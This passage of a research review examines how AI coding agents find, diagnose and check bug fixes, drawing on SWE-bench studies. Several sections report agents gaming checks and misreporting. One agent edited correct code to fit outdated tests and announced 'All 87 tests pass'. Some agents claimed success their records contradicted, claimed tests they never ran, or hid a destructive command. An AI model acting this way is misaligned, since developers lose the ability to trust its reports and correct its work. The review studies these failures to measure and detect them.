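| Mistral-Medium-3.5 | 157 | 16.0 | 16.7 | 60.3 | 7.1 |

Between the smallest and the largest Nemotron model, failures to find the file drop from about 210 tasks to 28, while failures to write the right patch barely change, from about 121 to 111. Wrong patches therefore make up a larger share of the largest model's failures, but this doesn't show that it is worse at writing patches. On some of the tasks where the smallest model never found the file, the largest one presumably found it and then wrote a wrong patch.

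Fan and colleagues' scheme has no stage for diagnosis. It labels an attempt a patch failure whether the agent reached the right lines but misunderstood the cause, or understood the cause but wrote bad code. The judge's labels seem fairly reliable. Human annotators checked 50 of them, and each annotator agreed with at least 87.5% of the labels they reviewed.

*What Resolve Rate Hides* (Shu, Chong and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,500 runs by agents using Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and GLM-5. The agents' choice of function helped to separate successful runs from failed ones, but their choice of file was too coarse to do so. There can still be more than one right place to repair a bug. Majgaonkar and colleagues found that only about 30% of successful patches on SWE-bench Verified changed every function that the reference patch changed, compared with about 15% of failed patches.

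Shu and colleagues also looked for bad habits in how agents search. The most consistent sign of trouble was the search loop, in which an agent keeps looking for the same evidence, although loops are a better indicator of how hard a set of tasks is than of why one run failed. According to *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026), Bouzenia and Pradel similarly found in 2025 that failed runs repeated actions without adapting, while successful ones balanced exploring, explaining and validating. The agents in the failed runs resembled Vessey's novices, who held on to an early idea and kept making changes.

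Mehtiyev and Assunção found that agents that waited longer before their first edit resolved more tasks (a correlation of 0.68 across 19 agents). Claude 3 Opus typically began with an edit and resolved 15% of the tasks, while an agent using Claude Opus 4.5 waited until about the ninth step and resolved most of them. But Opus 4.5 is also a much newer model, so the delay may have contributed little. In the six agents that the study examined more closely, the timing of the first edit hardly varied with the size of the repair. Human debuggers differ, and one of Li and Coblenz's developers, for example, fixed a simple fault after reading a single function.

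The length of a run is just as hard to interpret. Each of the 19 agents took between 14% and 112% more steps when it failed than when it succeeded. Majgaonkar and colleagues had found the same pattern and suggested stopping long runs early. But agents both take more steps and fail more often on harder tasks. When Mehtiyev and Assunção compared different agents on the same task, the successful ones took slightly more steps, 44.0 on average against 39.6. Stopping long runs would therefore also stop some agents that were about to succeed.

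Newer models don't share a single working style either. *Interpreting Coding Agents Through Their Behavioral Trajectories* (Badertdinov and Golubev, 2026) analysed 143,209 runs by 117 models. On one set of 110 tasks, Claude Opus 5 averaged 47.6 actions and GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 12.8, but both used close to 30% of their actions to read files and about one in eight to edit them. The paper also compared 60 pairs of agents that used the same harness and had nearly equal success rates. In every pair, the two agents differed measurably in how much they did, how much they explored or how often they ran tests.

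### Deciding what is wrong

An agent can find the right file and still misunderstand the fault. Mehtiyev and Assunção picked out 12 tasks that none of the 19 agents solved, although each required changing at most ten lines in one file. SWE-bench's annotators had estimated that each would take a person under an hour, and some under 15 minutes. The best agents found the right file on every task. Mehtiyev and Assunção attribute the failures on ten of the 12 tasks to poor architectural judgment, meaning that the agent treated a symptom instead of its cause or misjudged the scope of the change needed.

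One of these tasks comes from the plotting library Matplotlib. A figure has a resolution in dots per inch (DPI). On a high-density screen, such as that of a Mac with an M1 chip, Matplotlib doubles this value and keeps the original in a separate attribute, `_original_dpi`. The trouble starts when someone saves the figure with Python's `pickle` module and loads it again:

1. A figure starts at 200 DPI. The screen doubles this to 400, and `_original_dpi` stays at 200.
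2. To save the figure, `pickle` calls the method `__getstate__`, which hands over the doubled value, 400.
3. After loading, the figure treats 400 as its normal resolution, and the screen doubles it to 800.

Each further round of saving and loading doubles the value again. The reference patch adds three lines to `__getstate__`, which in outline do this:

```python
state["_dpi"] = state["_original_dpi"]   # save 200, not 400
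```

The best agent spent 61 steps on the task. It found the right file and saw that the DPI was doubling, but it mistook the doubling for the bug and edited four other files, which handle drawing on different kinds of screen, to stop it. Matplotlib doubles the DPI on purpose, to suit the screen. The bug is that this temporary value ends up in the saved data. The agent could have tested the two explanations by printing the DPI in the saved data, which should be 400 instead of 200 if the fault lies in saving.

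Other failures followed related patterns. In one, the agent changed a function that called the faulty function. In another, it changed the code that used a bad value instead of the code that produced it. Two tasks did not fit these patterns: in one, the agent wrote a correct fix and then abandoned it, and in the other, it did not know the right commands for the typesetting language TeX.

Some of these tasks may be unfair, however. OpenAI found that many tests in SWE-bench Verified reject correct patches, and a small task that all 19 agents failed is likely to have such a test. In one of the 12, the agent apparently adopted a fix suggested in the issue, while the developers had redesigned the code, so it is hard to say that the agent failed to find the cause. We also can't infer from the 12 tasks how common symptom-patching is in general, because Mehtiyev and Assunção chose them for being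 small and unsolved. Symptom-patching was not the main error in the human patches from Böhme and colleagues' study.

Agents can also stick with a wrong hypothesis after the evidence contradicts it. Majgaonkar and colleagues describe a task from the mathematics library SymPy in which a division of polynomials gave a wrong answer. Prometheus and OpenHands both reproduced the error and attributed it to the way the code handled symbols. Their edits led to new errors, which they patched with more code. Prometheus repeated this cycle several times without reconsidering its hypothesis. SWE-agent's hypothesis was that the program used the wrong kind of division. Its patch compares the result of a simplified calculation with the original expression and corrects any mismatch. The patch passed the tests, but it is a workaround compared with the developers' repair.

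Some benchmark tasks barely require a diagnosis. *What's in a Benchmark?* cites a manual review of 251 patches that SWE-agent wrote with GPT-4. In about a third of the cases, the issue contained the complete solution.

### Tracing wrong patches to false statements

Wang and colleagues tried to find out how much misunderstandings contribute to wrong patches. They ran two DeepSeek and two Qwen models, released between December 2025 and September 2026, on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro. Of the 400 resulting patches, 188 failed the hidden tests. The analysis had four steps:

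1. **Extract the claims.** GPT-5.6 Luna went through the models' reasoning and listed every statement about the task that someone could check, such as what a function returns or what the issue requires. It found 76,537 claims, about 191 per run.
2. **Check the claims.** An agent using the same model compared each claim with the original code and the documentation of the libraries. It did not see the patch or the test results.
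3. **Trace the defects.** For each failed patch, one of the researchers wrote an edit that made it pass, then searched the reasoning for false claims that could explain the defect.
4. **Correct and replay.** The researchers restored the run to the moment before submission, told the agent what was wrong with one claim and asked it to revise the patch.

At least 9.6% of the claims were false, an estimate that allows for the checking agent's own errors. False claims appeared in 97% of the successful runs. Most did no harm, either because the patch did not depend on them or because the agent later found out it was wrong. In one small example of hypothesis-driven debugging, Qwen3.8 assumed that a version-comparison tool would treat 5.4 and 5.4.0 as equal, then dropped the assumption when one of its own checks failed.

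The defects came from a few unchecked claims. Wang and colleagues linked 182 false claims to defects, in 127 of the 188 failed runs. In one task, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash had to reserve certain tags on a web forum for privileged users. The model wrote "Probably exact" about whether the comparison should be case-sensitive. But the forum's code converts every tag to lower case before storing it, so an ordinary user could create the reserved tag `locked` by typing `LOCKED`. Reading the code that stores tags, or trying one tag in capitals, would have revealed the mistake.

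| Result of correcting one false claim | Replays (of 182) |
|---|---|
| The agent fixed the linked defect | 162 (89.0%) |
| The patch passed more tests | 34 (18.7%) |
| The patch resolved the task | 21 (11.5%) |

The first two rows differ because many patches had other defects and because, in some cases, including the forum tags, the tests did not cover the behaviour the agent had fixed. Correcting all the linked claims in a run resolved 22 of the 188 failed attempts.

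Wang and colleagues take the 89% as confirmation that the false claims caused the defects. The figure is good evidence that agents can use a precise correction, but weaker evidence that the claims caused the defects. The researchers chose the claims after working out how to repair the patch, so each correction pointed towards a known defect. An agent might repair a defect that someone points out even if the false claim had never influenced its edit. Replays in which the researchers only asked the agent to look again would have helped to distinguish these explanations. The revisions were small, however, with a median of 13 changed lines, so the agents were not just rewriting everything.

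Despite the number of runs, the results also provide limited evidence about debugging. Several of the tasks that Wang and colleagues describe require new behaviour, such as the reserved tags, rather than a bug fix. Only 2.3% of all claims, and 2 of the 182 claims linked to defects, were about where the existing code falls short, a category that includes claims about the cause of a bug. Most of the harmful claims were about how existing code behaves, what the task requires or whether a proposed fix would work.

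In the other 61 failed runs, the researchers found no false claim behind the defect. In some of them, the agent reasoned correctly but made the wrong edit. DeepSeek-V3.2, for instance, planned to move a function into a new module. It deleted the function from the old module and imported it from the new one, but never added it there. People have this problem too. The participants in Böhme and colleagues' study diagnosed faults correctly more often than they repaired them.

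### Checking the patch

In Mehtiyev and Assunção's data, validation made up between 0.1% and 39.3% of an agent's steps, and agents that validated more tended to resolve more tasks (a correlation of 0.50). One exception, an agent using the model Doubao, resolved 78% of the tasks with almost no validation. Its first patches may usually have been good enough, or its harness may have run checks that the published trajectories leave out.

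Models that reason for longer also review their work more. Badertdinov and Golubev found that Claude Opus 4.8 inspected its changes after the last edit in 12.7% of runs at its lowest reasoning setting and 66.8% of runs at a much higher one. It used commands such as `git diff`, which displays the edited lines. Rereading an edit can catch a slip like the missing function, but it does not test whether the diagnosis was right.

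Some of the checking seems to make little difference to the score. Fan and colleagues tested a to-do list that the agent updates during the run. With the list, the median run of Nemotron-3 550B shrank from 108 turns to 74, mainly because the agent did less checking after its edit. The share of resolved tasks fell from 67.8% to 65.8%, which was not statistically significant. Either most of the extra checks were redundant, or they caught problems that the hidden tests do not cover.

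A check is also of little use if it rests on the same mistake as the patch. On the 12 unsolved tasks, the agents' patches passed the agents' own tests. For the Matplotlib figure, a test checking that the screen no longer doubles the DPI would pass even though the program still saves the wrong value.

Agents may do better than people at leaving other features intact. Breaking other features was the most common error in the human patches from Böhme and colleagues' study, whereas every agent on SWEeper-Bench passed the test of nearby features on at least 97.5% of the tasks. But the comparison favors the agents, because Böhme and colleagues reviewed each patch by hand, while SWEeper-Bench runs one scripted test of nearby features per task. An agent that never touches the faulty code will usually pass that test.

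## Do passing tests and an agent's own report show that the fault is repaired?

Passing tests and an agent's own report do not reliably show that the fault is repaired. Most patches that pass SWE-bench's hidden tests are probably correct, but audits suggest that between a tenth and a fifth are wrong. The tests that agents run before submitting are weaker evidence, because agents tend to keep editing until those tests pass. An agent's final report adds little evidence beyond the checks it is based on, and often overstates what they established.

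### Wrong patches that pass the hidden tests

SWE-bench tests each patch with only the test files that the developers changed when they repaired the issue, not the project's whole test suite. Wang, Pradel and Liu, whose study supplied the earlier SymPy example, ran the full suites on 877 passing patches by three agents (CodeStory, LearnByInteract and OpenHands), and 68 (7.8%) failed tests that the reference patch passed. One of these, for a Django issue about storing session data in an older format, passed SWE-bench's hidden tests but failed a test of the existing function that reads that format. That test was in a file the developers had not changed, so SWE-bench did not run it.

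Even the full suite covers only what the developers thought to test. Wang and colleagues therefore built PatchDiff, a tool that writes new tests on which a passing patch and the reference patch behave differently. It works in four steps:

1. PatchDiff runs the project's tests and records how they reach the edited code. From the functions that the developers' tests call directly, it picks up to ten, preferring those closest to the edit.
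2. For each function, it gives a language model (GPT-4o mini) both patches and the surrounding code. It asks for ten test files that pass with one patch and fail with the other.
3. If a test fails with both patches, the model sees the results from the reference patch and has two chances to correct the test.
4. PatchDiff runs each remaining test 20 times with each patch, and keeps it only if it passes every time with one patch and fails at least once with the other.

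For the SymPy patch, PatchDiff generated a test that creates a point with an imaginary coordinate while automatic evaluation is off. SymPy raises the proper error with the reference patch but accepts the point with the agent's patch.

PatchDiff found a difference for 260 of the 877 patches, or 29.6%. This is not the share of wrong patches, because two correct patches can differ in cases where nobody has specified what the program should do. Wang and colleagues reviewed 77 of the 260 by hand:

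| Verdict | Patches |
|---|---|
| Wrong: broke something that had worked | 11 |
| Wrong: repaired the issue only in part | 6 |
| Wrong: added an unnecessary change in behaviour | 3 |
| Wrong: contained a plain coding error | 2 |
| Correct | 4 |
| Impossible to decide | 51 |

A Matplotlib issue shows why most cases could not be decided. Saving a figure with `pickle` crashed because the figure held a reference to its canvas, the object that draws it on screen. The agent's patch leaves the canvas out of the saved data, so a reloaded figure has none. With the reference patch, the canvas is still available after loading. The issue requests only a fix for the crash, and neither the issue nor the project specifies which behaviour is right.

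Agents can fill some gaps in an issue by experiment. *REAgent* (Kuang, Tao and colleagues, 2026) describes a Django issue about compressed files whose names end in `.Z`. The issue does not give the name that Python's `mimetypes` library uses for this kind of compression. An agent using DeepSeek-V3.2 assumed the name was "Z", and its patch was wrong. It could have found the right name by calling the library once. No such experiment would settle the question about the canvas, so the agent would have to ask the user.

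Wang and colleagues estimate that 11% of the passing patches were wrong, which inflates the agents' scores by about six percentage points. They extrapolated from the sample and added 23 wrong patches that only the full test suites had exposed. The estimate is conservative because it counts every undecidable patch as correct. If all of those were wrong, the same calculation would give about 31%.

The most common error was breaking something that had worked, as in Böhme and colleagues' study of professional programmers. The agents' patches also did too much more often than too little. In 21 of the 77 cases, the difference came from a change that the reference patch did not make at all, and in only four cases it came from a change that the agent left out.

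Older repair tools did far worse. Wang and colleagues cite a manual review of 84 plausible patches on the Java benchmark Defects4J, which found only 11 correct. Today's models are much better at programming, but the older tools also had access to the tests and searched for edits that passed them, whereas agents on SWE-bench never see the tests used to grade them. Wang and colleagues also cite a 2015 study in which tests hidden from a repair tool helped expose its incorrect patches.

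### Stronger tests can be too strict

Later audits have found more wrong patches. In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) added tests to SWE-bench Verified. They first wrote tests for relevant code that the existing tests never ran. Then they generated patches that were wrong but looked right, and wrote tests to catch them. This strengthened the tests for about half of the 500 tasks.

The new tests rejected 19.8% of the previously passing patches from the top 30 agents. The leading agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, and it dropped to fifth place. Rankings therefore also depend on the tests, because the earlier tests had accepted more wrong patches from some agents than from others.

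Part of the gap between 11% and 19.8% comes from how each study decides that a patch is wrong. Wang and colleagues counted only patches that failed the developers' own tests or that a person judged to be certainly wrong. Yu and colleagues counted every patch that failed a new test, so their figure depends on the new tests being fair. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) reports that, before the main evaluation, they inspected all 500 tasks, found 53 with new tests that depended on particular behaviour of the reference patch, and revised or removed those tests. In the manual review of SWE-agent's patches that *What's in a Benchmark?* cites, 12.75% were wrong but passed, which is between the other two estimates.

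The original tests can also be too strict. In OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified, at least six experienced engineers reviewed each of 138 tasks that models solved inconsistently. According to *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (Cuadron and Gupta, 2026), the audit shows that more than 16% of all tasks in the benchmark have defects, and this is a minimum because OpenAI did not review the other tasks. *SWEPatchTest* (2026) describes an audit of SWE-bench Pro by a language model, with human review. The audit scored each task's tests on how strong their checks were, whether they failed on the faulty code, whether they were relevant to the issue and whether they avoided demanding one particular implementation. It kept only 461 of 731 tasks.

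SWE-bench therefore passes some wrong patches and fails some correct ones, and these errors don't necessarily cancel out in a given agent's score.

### Tests that agents write for themselves

While it works, an agent has to rely on the project's existing tests and any it writes itself. *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) analysed 5,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified. The runs covered six models from 2025, all using mini-SWE-agent, a simple harness that gives the model a command line and briefly recommends testing edge cases. The last two columns are averages for resolved tasks on which the model wrote at least one test file.

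| Model | Tasks resolved | Tasks with a new test file | Assertions | Printed values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.4% | 83.6% | 5.1 | 20.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 74.2% | 62.0% | 1.5 | 4.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 71.8% | 2.4% | – | – |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 63.4% | 97.6% | 2.9 | 19.0 |
| MiniMax M2 | 61.0% | 98.6% | 7.4 | 30.7 |
| DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner | 60.0% | 88.4% | 3.6 | 15.9 |

Models that wrote tests more often did not solve more tasks. GPT-5.2 almost never wrote a test file but came within three points of the best score. It could still have tested its patches, because the count excludes runs of the project's existing tests and short checks typed at the command line.

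Much of the code in agents' tests prints values without checking them, so it cannot fail when a value is wrong. An assertion such as `assert result == expected` stops the program with an error if the two values differ, while `print(result)` only displays a value. In about 8,000 test files, Chen and colleagues counted 44,196 print statements and 8,796 assertions, or more than five prints and about one assertion per file.

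Print statements are useful for finding a fault. In the `find` example, printing the text at the pointer directly tests the hypothesis. But print statements are weaker as a final check, because someone has to know what the output should be and notice when it is wrong. The Gentoo user had the output that revealed the problem on screen and still approved the `find` patch.

Assertions have a different weakness. Between 52% and 60% of each model's assertions checked for one exact value, which the agent had chosen. If the agent has misunderstood what the program should do, its test will check that the program matches that misunderstanding.

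To see whether writing tests affects the result, Chen and colleagues changed the instructions for four models and reran all 500 tasks. They told GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro to write at least one new test file, and told Kimi K2 Thinking and DeepSeek v3.2 not to write any.

| Model | New instruction | Resolved before | Resolved after | Change in input tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | write tests | 359 | 359 | +9.0% |
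| Gemini 3 Pro | write tests | 371 | 366 | −3.7% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | write no tests | 317 | 304 | −49.0% |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | write no tests | 300 | 291 | −32.9% |

GPT-5.2 wrote test files on 466 more tasks than before, but its score did not change because it solved 27 tasks that it had previously failed and failed 27 that it had previously solved. None of the four changes in score was statistically significant. Token use fell sharply for Kimi and DeepSeek, with Kimi using about half as many input tokens (the units of text that a model reads).

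Self-written tests may still be useful. The results are compatible with a loss of up to 6.4 percentage points for Kimi and 5.8 for DeepSeek. Chen and colleagues also ran each condition only once per task, and agents that could not create test files could still run existing ones. In addition, the score stays the same if a self-written test leads an agent to fix an error that the hidden tests don't cover. Still, the experiment gives no sign that simply asking for more test files makes agents repair more bugs.

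### Mistakes that follow a passing test run

Cuadron and Gupta studied what agents do just before they submit work that turns out to be wrong. They took 280 sequences of 20 consecutive changes from the histories of 140 Python projects and turned each change into a request. The requests include new features as well as repairs. An agent receives each request in a new conversation and works on the code it left after the previous one. Hidden tests check every submission, but the agent never learns the result. If the agent submits its work as complete and the hidden tests for that request fail, they call it a silent miss.

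Ten models made 55,487 submissions and ran tests before 97% of them. The silent-miss rate was 8.6% overall and 8.3% for submissions that followed a passing test run. Those submissions accounted for 59% of all silent misses. These figures imply a miss rate of about 9% for the other submissions, so a passing run made very little difference.

A closer comparison used 300 silent misses and 300 accepted submissions from earlier runs of five models. An odds ratio above 1 means the behaviour was more common before a miss. If the range in brackets includes 1, the sample shows no clear association.

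| Before submitting, the agent | Silent misses | Accepted work | Odds ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ran the project's test suite | 85.0% | 80.0% | 1.44 (0.90–2.29) |
| Ended on a passing test run | 78.0% | 73.0% | 1.33 (0.91–1.98) |
| Saw a test fail | 76.7% | 62.3% | 2.08 (1.41–3.07) |
| Wrote a test | 21.7% | 10.0% | 2.56 (1.57–4.62) |

These are correlations, and the last row shows how misleading they could be. Writing a test surely does not cause mistakes. Agents probably write more tests on hard requests, where they also make more mistakes. The same effect could hide a real benefit from running the test suite. Nearly every agent ran some kind of test, so there is no good comparison with agents that ran none. The data also do not include errors that agents caught and fixed, since those never became misses.

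The hidden tests may also be flawed. Cuadron and Gupta had language models investigate all 4,787 requests on which an agent failed a new test or broke an old one. In 795 cases, about one in six, the models concluded that a hidden test was stricter than the request or conflicted with it. The comparison still supports a narrower conclusion, that a pass on an agent's last test run is almost no evidence that its work is right.

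In at least 43 of the 300 silent misses, the agent submitted its patch even though a test that later failed in grading was also failing when it last appeared in the agent's own output.

An agent can also damage correct code by making tests pass. An early request in a Python project called `lkml` asked for a function that writes a name followed by a space and an opening brace. Two of the tests the agent could see were outdated and still expected a colon after the name, while the developers' updated versions were hidden. Two requests later, while adding a different function, Claude Fable 5 noticed that these two tests were failing. It set its own edit aside, ran the tests again and correctly concluded that the failures predated its edit. It then changed the code to add the colon, without establishing whether the code or the tests were out of date, and reported "All 87 tests pass". The change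 broke two hidden tests.

Asking another agent to review the work does not solve the problem. Cuadron and Gupta gave ten models 2,180 finished implementations each, half of them wrong, and the models judged 53% of them correctly on average. The Claude, GLM and Kimi models accepted 77% to 95% of the wrong implementations. The three GPT models were stricter but rejected 41% to 58% of the correct ones.

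Agents do better when an external check shows that they are wrong. After a message saying only that verification had failed, five models repaired between 29% and 45% of their silent misses in one round. For GPT-5.6 and Kimi K3, the researchers also named the failing tests, which raised the repair rate from about 30% to about 46%. Without the test names, reaching that rate took roughly three rounds.

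### What agents report about their work

Developers who hand a task to an agent often read only its final report. Yang, He and colleagues (2026) studied such reports in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, using recorded conversations between developers and agents. They call a claim unfaithful if the record of the agent's work contradicts it or does not support it. The term doesn't imply intent to deceive, and a claim is not unfaithful merely because the agent ran no test.

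An analysis of what goes wrong covered 339 claims that a user had challenged and the agent had then admitted were wrong or unsupported. A claim could fall into more than one category.

| Problem with the claim | Claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| It overstated what the work achieved | 235 | An agent wrote "Done" after pushing its changes to the wrong repository |
| It misdescribed an observation | 45 | An agent wrote "All clean" when the output showed only that a checker had examined 236 files |
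| It gave an unproven cause or a false technical rule | 42 | An agent named one audio component as the cause of silence without isolating it |
| It credited evidence to the wrong thing | 28 | An agent called a new version healthy when the health check had tested the old one |

In 56 of the claims, the agent presented a partial step or check as proof that something worked. One agent rebuilt a plugin that made a program hang at startup. It tested the plugin with a stand-in for the real program, saw it start in 19 milliseconds and told the user that it should start normally. The user tried it immediately, and the program still hung. The test did not involve the services that the plugin would interact with in actual use.

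In the audio case, the agent reported a hypothesis as a diagnosis, in Zeller's terms. Another agent had suggested that the component might not be receiving sound, but the agent wrote in its final report that the component "doesn't carry audio data". This was one of 25 claims that presented an unproven cause as established.

These proportions cover only the problems that users noticed. Users are more likely to notice that a plugin still hangs than that a report miscounts some files, so overstated success may make up a larger share of these problems than of unfaithful claims in general. To measure how common unfaithful claims are, Yang and colleagues checked 435 reports from a random sample of sessions. They found at least one unfaithful claim in 162 reports (37%) and three or more in 57.

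Other studies report much lower rates. *AgentSWE* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) asked coding agents to build or improve other agents, and compared the builders' final reports with their own records. Nine of 61 reports claimed a completion that the records contradicted. None of the reports that admitted partial failure did so. *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (Parikh, 2026) tested 14 combinations of model and harness on small repositories that each offered a proper solution and a shortcut that looked finished. Most combinations never reported the job as done after taking the shortcut. Codex and Gemini CLI each did so twice in 12 runs.

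The studies were counting different things:

| Study | What counted | How often |
|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | at least one claim that the record contradicts or does not support | 37% of 435 reports |
| *AgentSWE* | a claim of completion that the agent's own record contradicts | 15% of 61 reports |
| Cuadron and Gupta | work submitted as complete that fails its hidden tests | 8.6% of 55,487 submissions |
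| Parikh | taking a shortcut and reporting the job as done | never in 12 runs for most agents, twice for two |

One overconfident sentence in a long report is enough to count in Yang and colleagues' study. Parikh counts an agent only if it takes a particular shortcut and then presents it as finished work, so an agent that does the job properly but exaggerates its testing is not counted. A separate tally in Parikh's study includes agents that claimed passing tests without running any, ran a destructive command without mentioning it, or edited files and then said almost nothing. Gemini CLI did one of these things in five of 18 runs and Claude Code in two. With only three runs per scenario, Parikh's results could also miss behaviour that occurs in a few percent of runs.

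An agent's report can also match everything the agent saw even though the work fails. In *AgentSWE*, builders could test their work on two example cases before evaluators tried it on six others. Eleven of the runs that built an agent from scratch scored at least 90 out of 100 on the examples but averaged 9.9 on the other cases. A builder could have reported those high scores truthfully. Together, the studies suggest that agents seldom present a known shortcut as finished work but often conclude much more than their evidence supports.

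Readers can at least check an agent's report against the trajectory, the record of what it did. Yang and colleagues used GPT-6 Astra to build a detector that searches the trajectory for evidence supporting each claim in the report. It caught 87% of the unfaithful claims, compared with 60% when the same model was simply asked to find any, and 91% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. This is far better than the near-chance results of Cuadron and Gupta's reviewers, but the task is also easier. For example, the detector can flag that an agent tested a plugin only with a stand-in without having to determine whether the plugin works.

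### What makes a check informative

A passing check is good evidence if correct patches pass it much more often than wrong ones do. In terms of probability, a pass multiplies the odds that the patch is correct by this ratio:

> share of correct patches that pass ÷ share of wrong patches that pass

If every correct patch passes the tests and only one wrong patch in ten does, a pass raises the odds that a patch is correct tenfold. In Cuadron and Gupta's sample, the last test run passed for 73% of the accepted submissions and 78% of the silent misses, a ratio of 0.94, so a pass left the odds almost unchanged. An agent that edits until its tests pass will usually end on a pass whether or not it has understood the fault, though the same tests could have been informative the first time they ran.

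A reproduction test must therefore fail on the faulty code before anyone relies on it. *Beyond Fail-to-Pass* (2026) reports that SWT-bench, a benchmark for writing such tests, scores them on whether they fail on the old code and pass after the developers' repair. An agent does not have the developers' repair, but it can always run its test on the unedited code. Regression tests are an exception, since they should pass both before and after the repair.

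A test that fails on the faulty code may still pass on a wrong patch, as the `find` test that tries only `-2` shows. An agent can look for this weakness as Yu and colleagues did, by writing a plausible but wrong patch and checking whether any test fails on it. The agent can use its diagnosis to choose which wrong patches to try, such as one that handles only the minus sign.

The expected result should also come from a source other than the patch, or the test may repeat the patch's mistake, as with the doubled resolution in Matplotlib. A test that follows one solution too closely rejects other correct solutions, as in the 53 tasks from Yu and colleagues' inspection.

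A check based on the rule for `-mtime` avoids all of these problems. Any file's age in whole days is less than, equal to or greater than *n*, so each file should appear in exactly one of the lists for `-n`, `n` and `+n`. The faulty code fails this check because a two-day-old file appears in all three lists when *n* is 2. The patch that handles only the minus sign also fails, because that file appears under both `2` and `+2`. A correct patch passes however its author wrote it. The output that the Gentoo user approved would also have failed the check.

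## Does a debugger or a required diagnosis make agents repair better?

Developers can give an agent different tools or instructions to change how it debugs without retraining its model. A debugger adds little for an agent that can already run code. Agents repair more bugs when a tool gives them a compact account of a failing run, and perhaps also when they have to investigate before editing. The evidence that writing down hypotheses helps is much weaker.

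AutoSD, a system from 2023, prompts a model to follow the textbook debugging procedure. The model writes a hypothesis about the fault, predicts a result and writes an experiment for a debugger to run. It then uses the actual result to judge the hypothesis. *Empowering Autonomous Debugging Agents with Efficient Dynamic Analysis* (Xiang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) lists AutoSD among the systems that depend on good tests or assertions, which an agent working from a bug report may not have.

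An agent that follows this prompt states hypotheses, sees more of the program's internal state and does more work before it edits. If it then repairs more bugs, any of these changes could be the reason. Later experiments vary some of them separately.

### Stepping through a program or reading a summary

*debug-gym* (2025) is a text-based environment in which a language model can use a debugger while it repairs code. Its experiments used the Aider, Mini-nightmare and SWE-bench benchmarks. *Do Coding Agents Still Need a Debugger?* (Daxerer, Glock and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in the SWE-bench Lite experiments, access to `pdb`, Python's standard debugger, lowered the repair rates of GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini but raised those of reasoning models such as o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

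Debuggers suit people better than they suit language models. A person can move to the next line with a keypress and glance at the variables, but an agent has to run the whole model again for every command, and each command returns only part of the program's state.

Xiang and colleagues give an example from the astronomy library Astropy. The function `separability_matrix` works out which outputs of a mathematical model depend on which inputs. When one model contained another, the function reported dependencies that did not exist. An agent using Claude Sonnet 3.7 without a debugger edited the code, reran it and got the same wrong matrix. With the debugger `pdb`, it made no clear progress in 29 exchanges.

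Xiang and colleagues built a tool that summarises a whole function call. The summary contains the arguments, the return value, each line that ran and the variables it changed, and links to the functions before and after it in the chain of calls. For the Astropy bug, it shows that `_cstack` receives a correct matrix and returns a wrong one. The agent can then stop the program inside `_cstack` and find the line that fills an array with ones instead of copying the input. Zeller made the same kind of check in his sorting example, but there the data was already wrong when it reached the function.

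The tool resolved more tasks than `pdb` on SWE-bench Verified with all four models:

| Model | No debugger | `pdb` | Function summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 55.0% | 55.8% | 63.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 44.4% | 45.0% | 51.2% |
| GPT-4o | 32.6% | 31.2% | 36.2% |
| Qwen3 32B | 29.2% | 28.4% | 31.4% |

With `pdb`, Claude Sonnet 3.7 tried to debug in 191 tasks and gave up in 53% of them. With the summaries, it resolved 62 tasks that it had failed without a debugger, and failed 18 that it had resolved without one. Each figure comes from a single run of the benchmark, but chance alone is unlikely to produce 62 gains against 18 losses.

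Another experiment on SWE-bench Lite added the parts of the summary one by one. The agent resolved 130 tasks with no summary and 142 with the record of executed lines. Adding the arguments brought the total to 145, and adding the return value brought it to 152. The last two gains are small enough to be noise. All four models are also old, and stronger models may be better at inferring what a function does from its code.

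### A debugger compared with a shell

Most experiments add a debugger to an agent that already has a shell, a command line that can run any program. This makes it hard to separate the value of the debugger from the effect of having more tools. To avoid this problem, *Pdb or Not to Be* (Magnuson, Kitanidis and Lee, 2026) compared an agent that could run shell commands with one that instead had `pdb` and a restricted way to run Python scripts. The only other difference was that the debugger agent could not edit until it had successfully run one debugger command, a rule added because it had tended to edit blindly. Both agents could read and run the failing tests, which SWE-bench normally hides.

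Each agent attempted all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified three times with each of two open-weight models. A third agent had both tools.

| Tools | Nemotron-3-Ultra | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|
| Shell | 56.7% | 56.7% |
| Debugger | 49.6% | 40.3% |
| Shell and debugger | 58.1% | 57.9% |

The debugger was a poor substitute for the shell, and adding it to the shell raised the score by less than two points. It could still be valuable if it helped agents fix different bugs. In any single pair of runs, the agents with and without the debugger each solved some tasks that the other failed, but two runs of the same agent also solve different tasks because the model's output varies.

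Magnuson and colleagues devised a metric to separate these explanations. It estimates the chance that at least one of several attempts succeeds when each attempt comes from a different agent. For two agents and one task, it is:

> 1 − (share of the first agent's runs that fail × share of the second agent's runs that fail)

Suppose the shell agent solves a task in one of its three runs and the debugger agent solves it in two of its three. With one run from each agent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (2/3 × 1/3), or 7/9. With two runs from the shell agent, the chance is lower, at 2/3, because two of the three possible pairs include its successful run.

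Over the whole benchmark, a mixed pair of attempts solved fewer tasks than two shell attempts. With Nemotron, the mixed pair solved 60.3% and the two shell attempts solved 62.7%. With GPT-OSS, the figures were 60.0% and 64.7%. Magnuson and colleagues conclude that most of the apparent specialisation was due to chance.

Their own pilot shows that a single run can be misleading. Nemotron resolved 57.0% of the tasks with the debugger and 55.6% with the shell, the reverse of the later result. They attribute much of the pilot's pattern to chance. However, the debugger agent later scored 49.6%, more than seven points lower, with a standard deviation of only 1.4 points across three runs, so something in the set-up probably changed as well.

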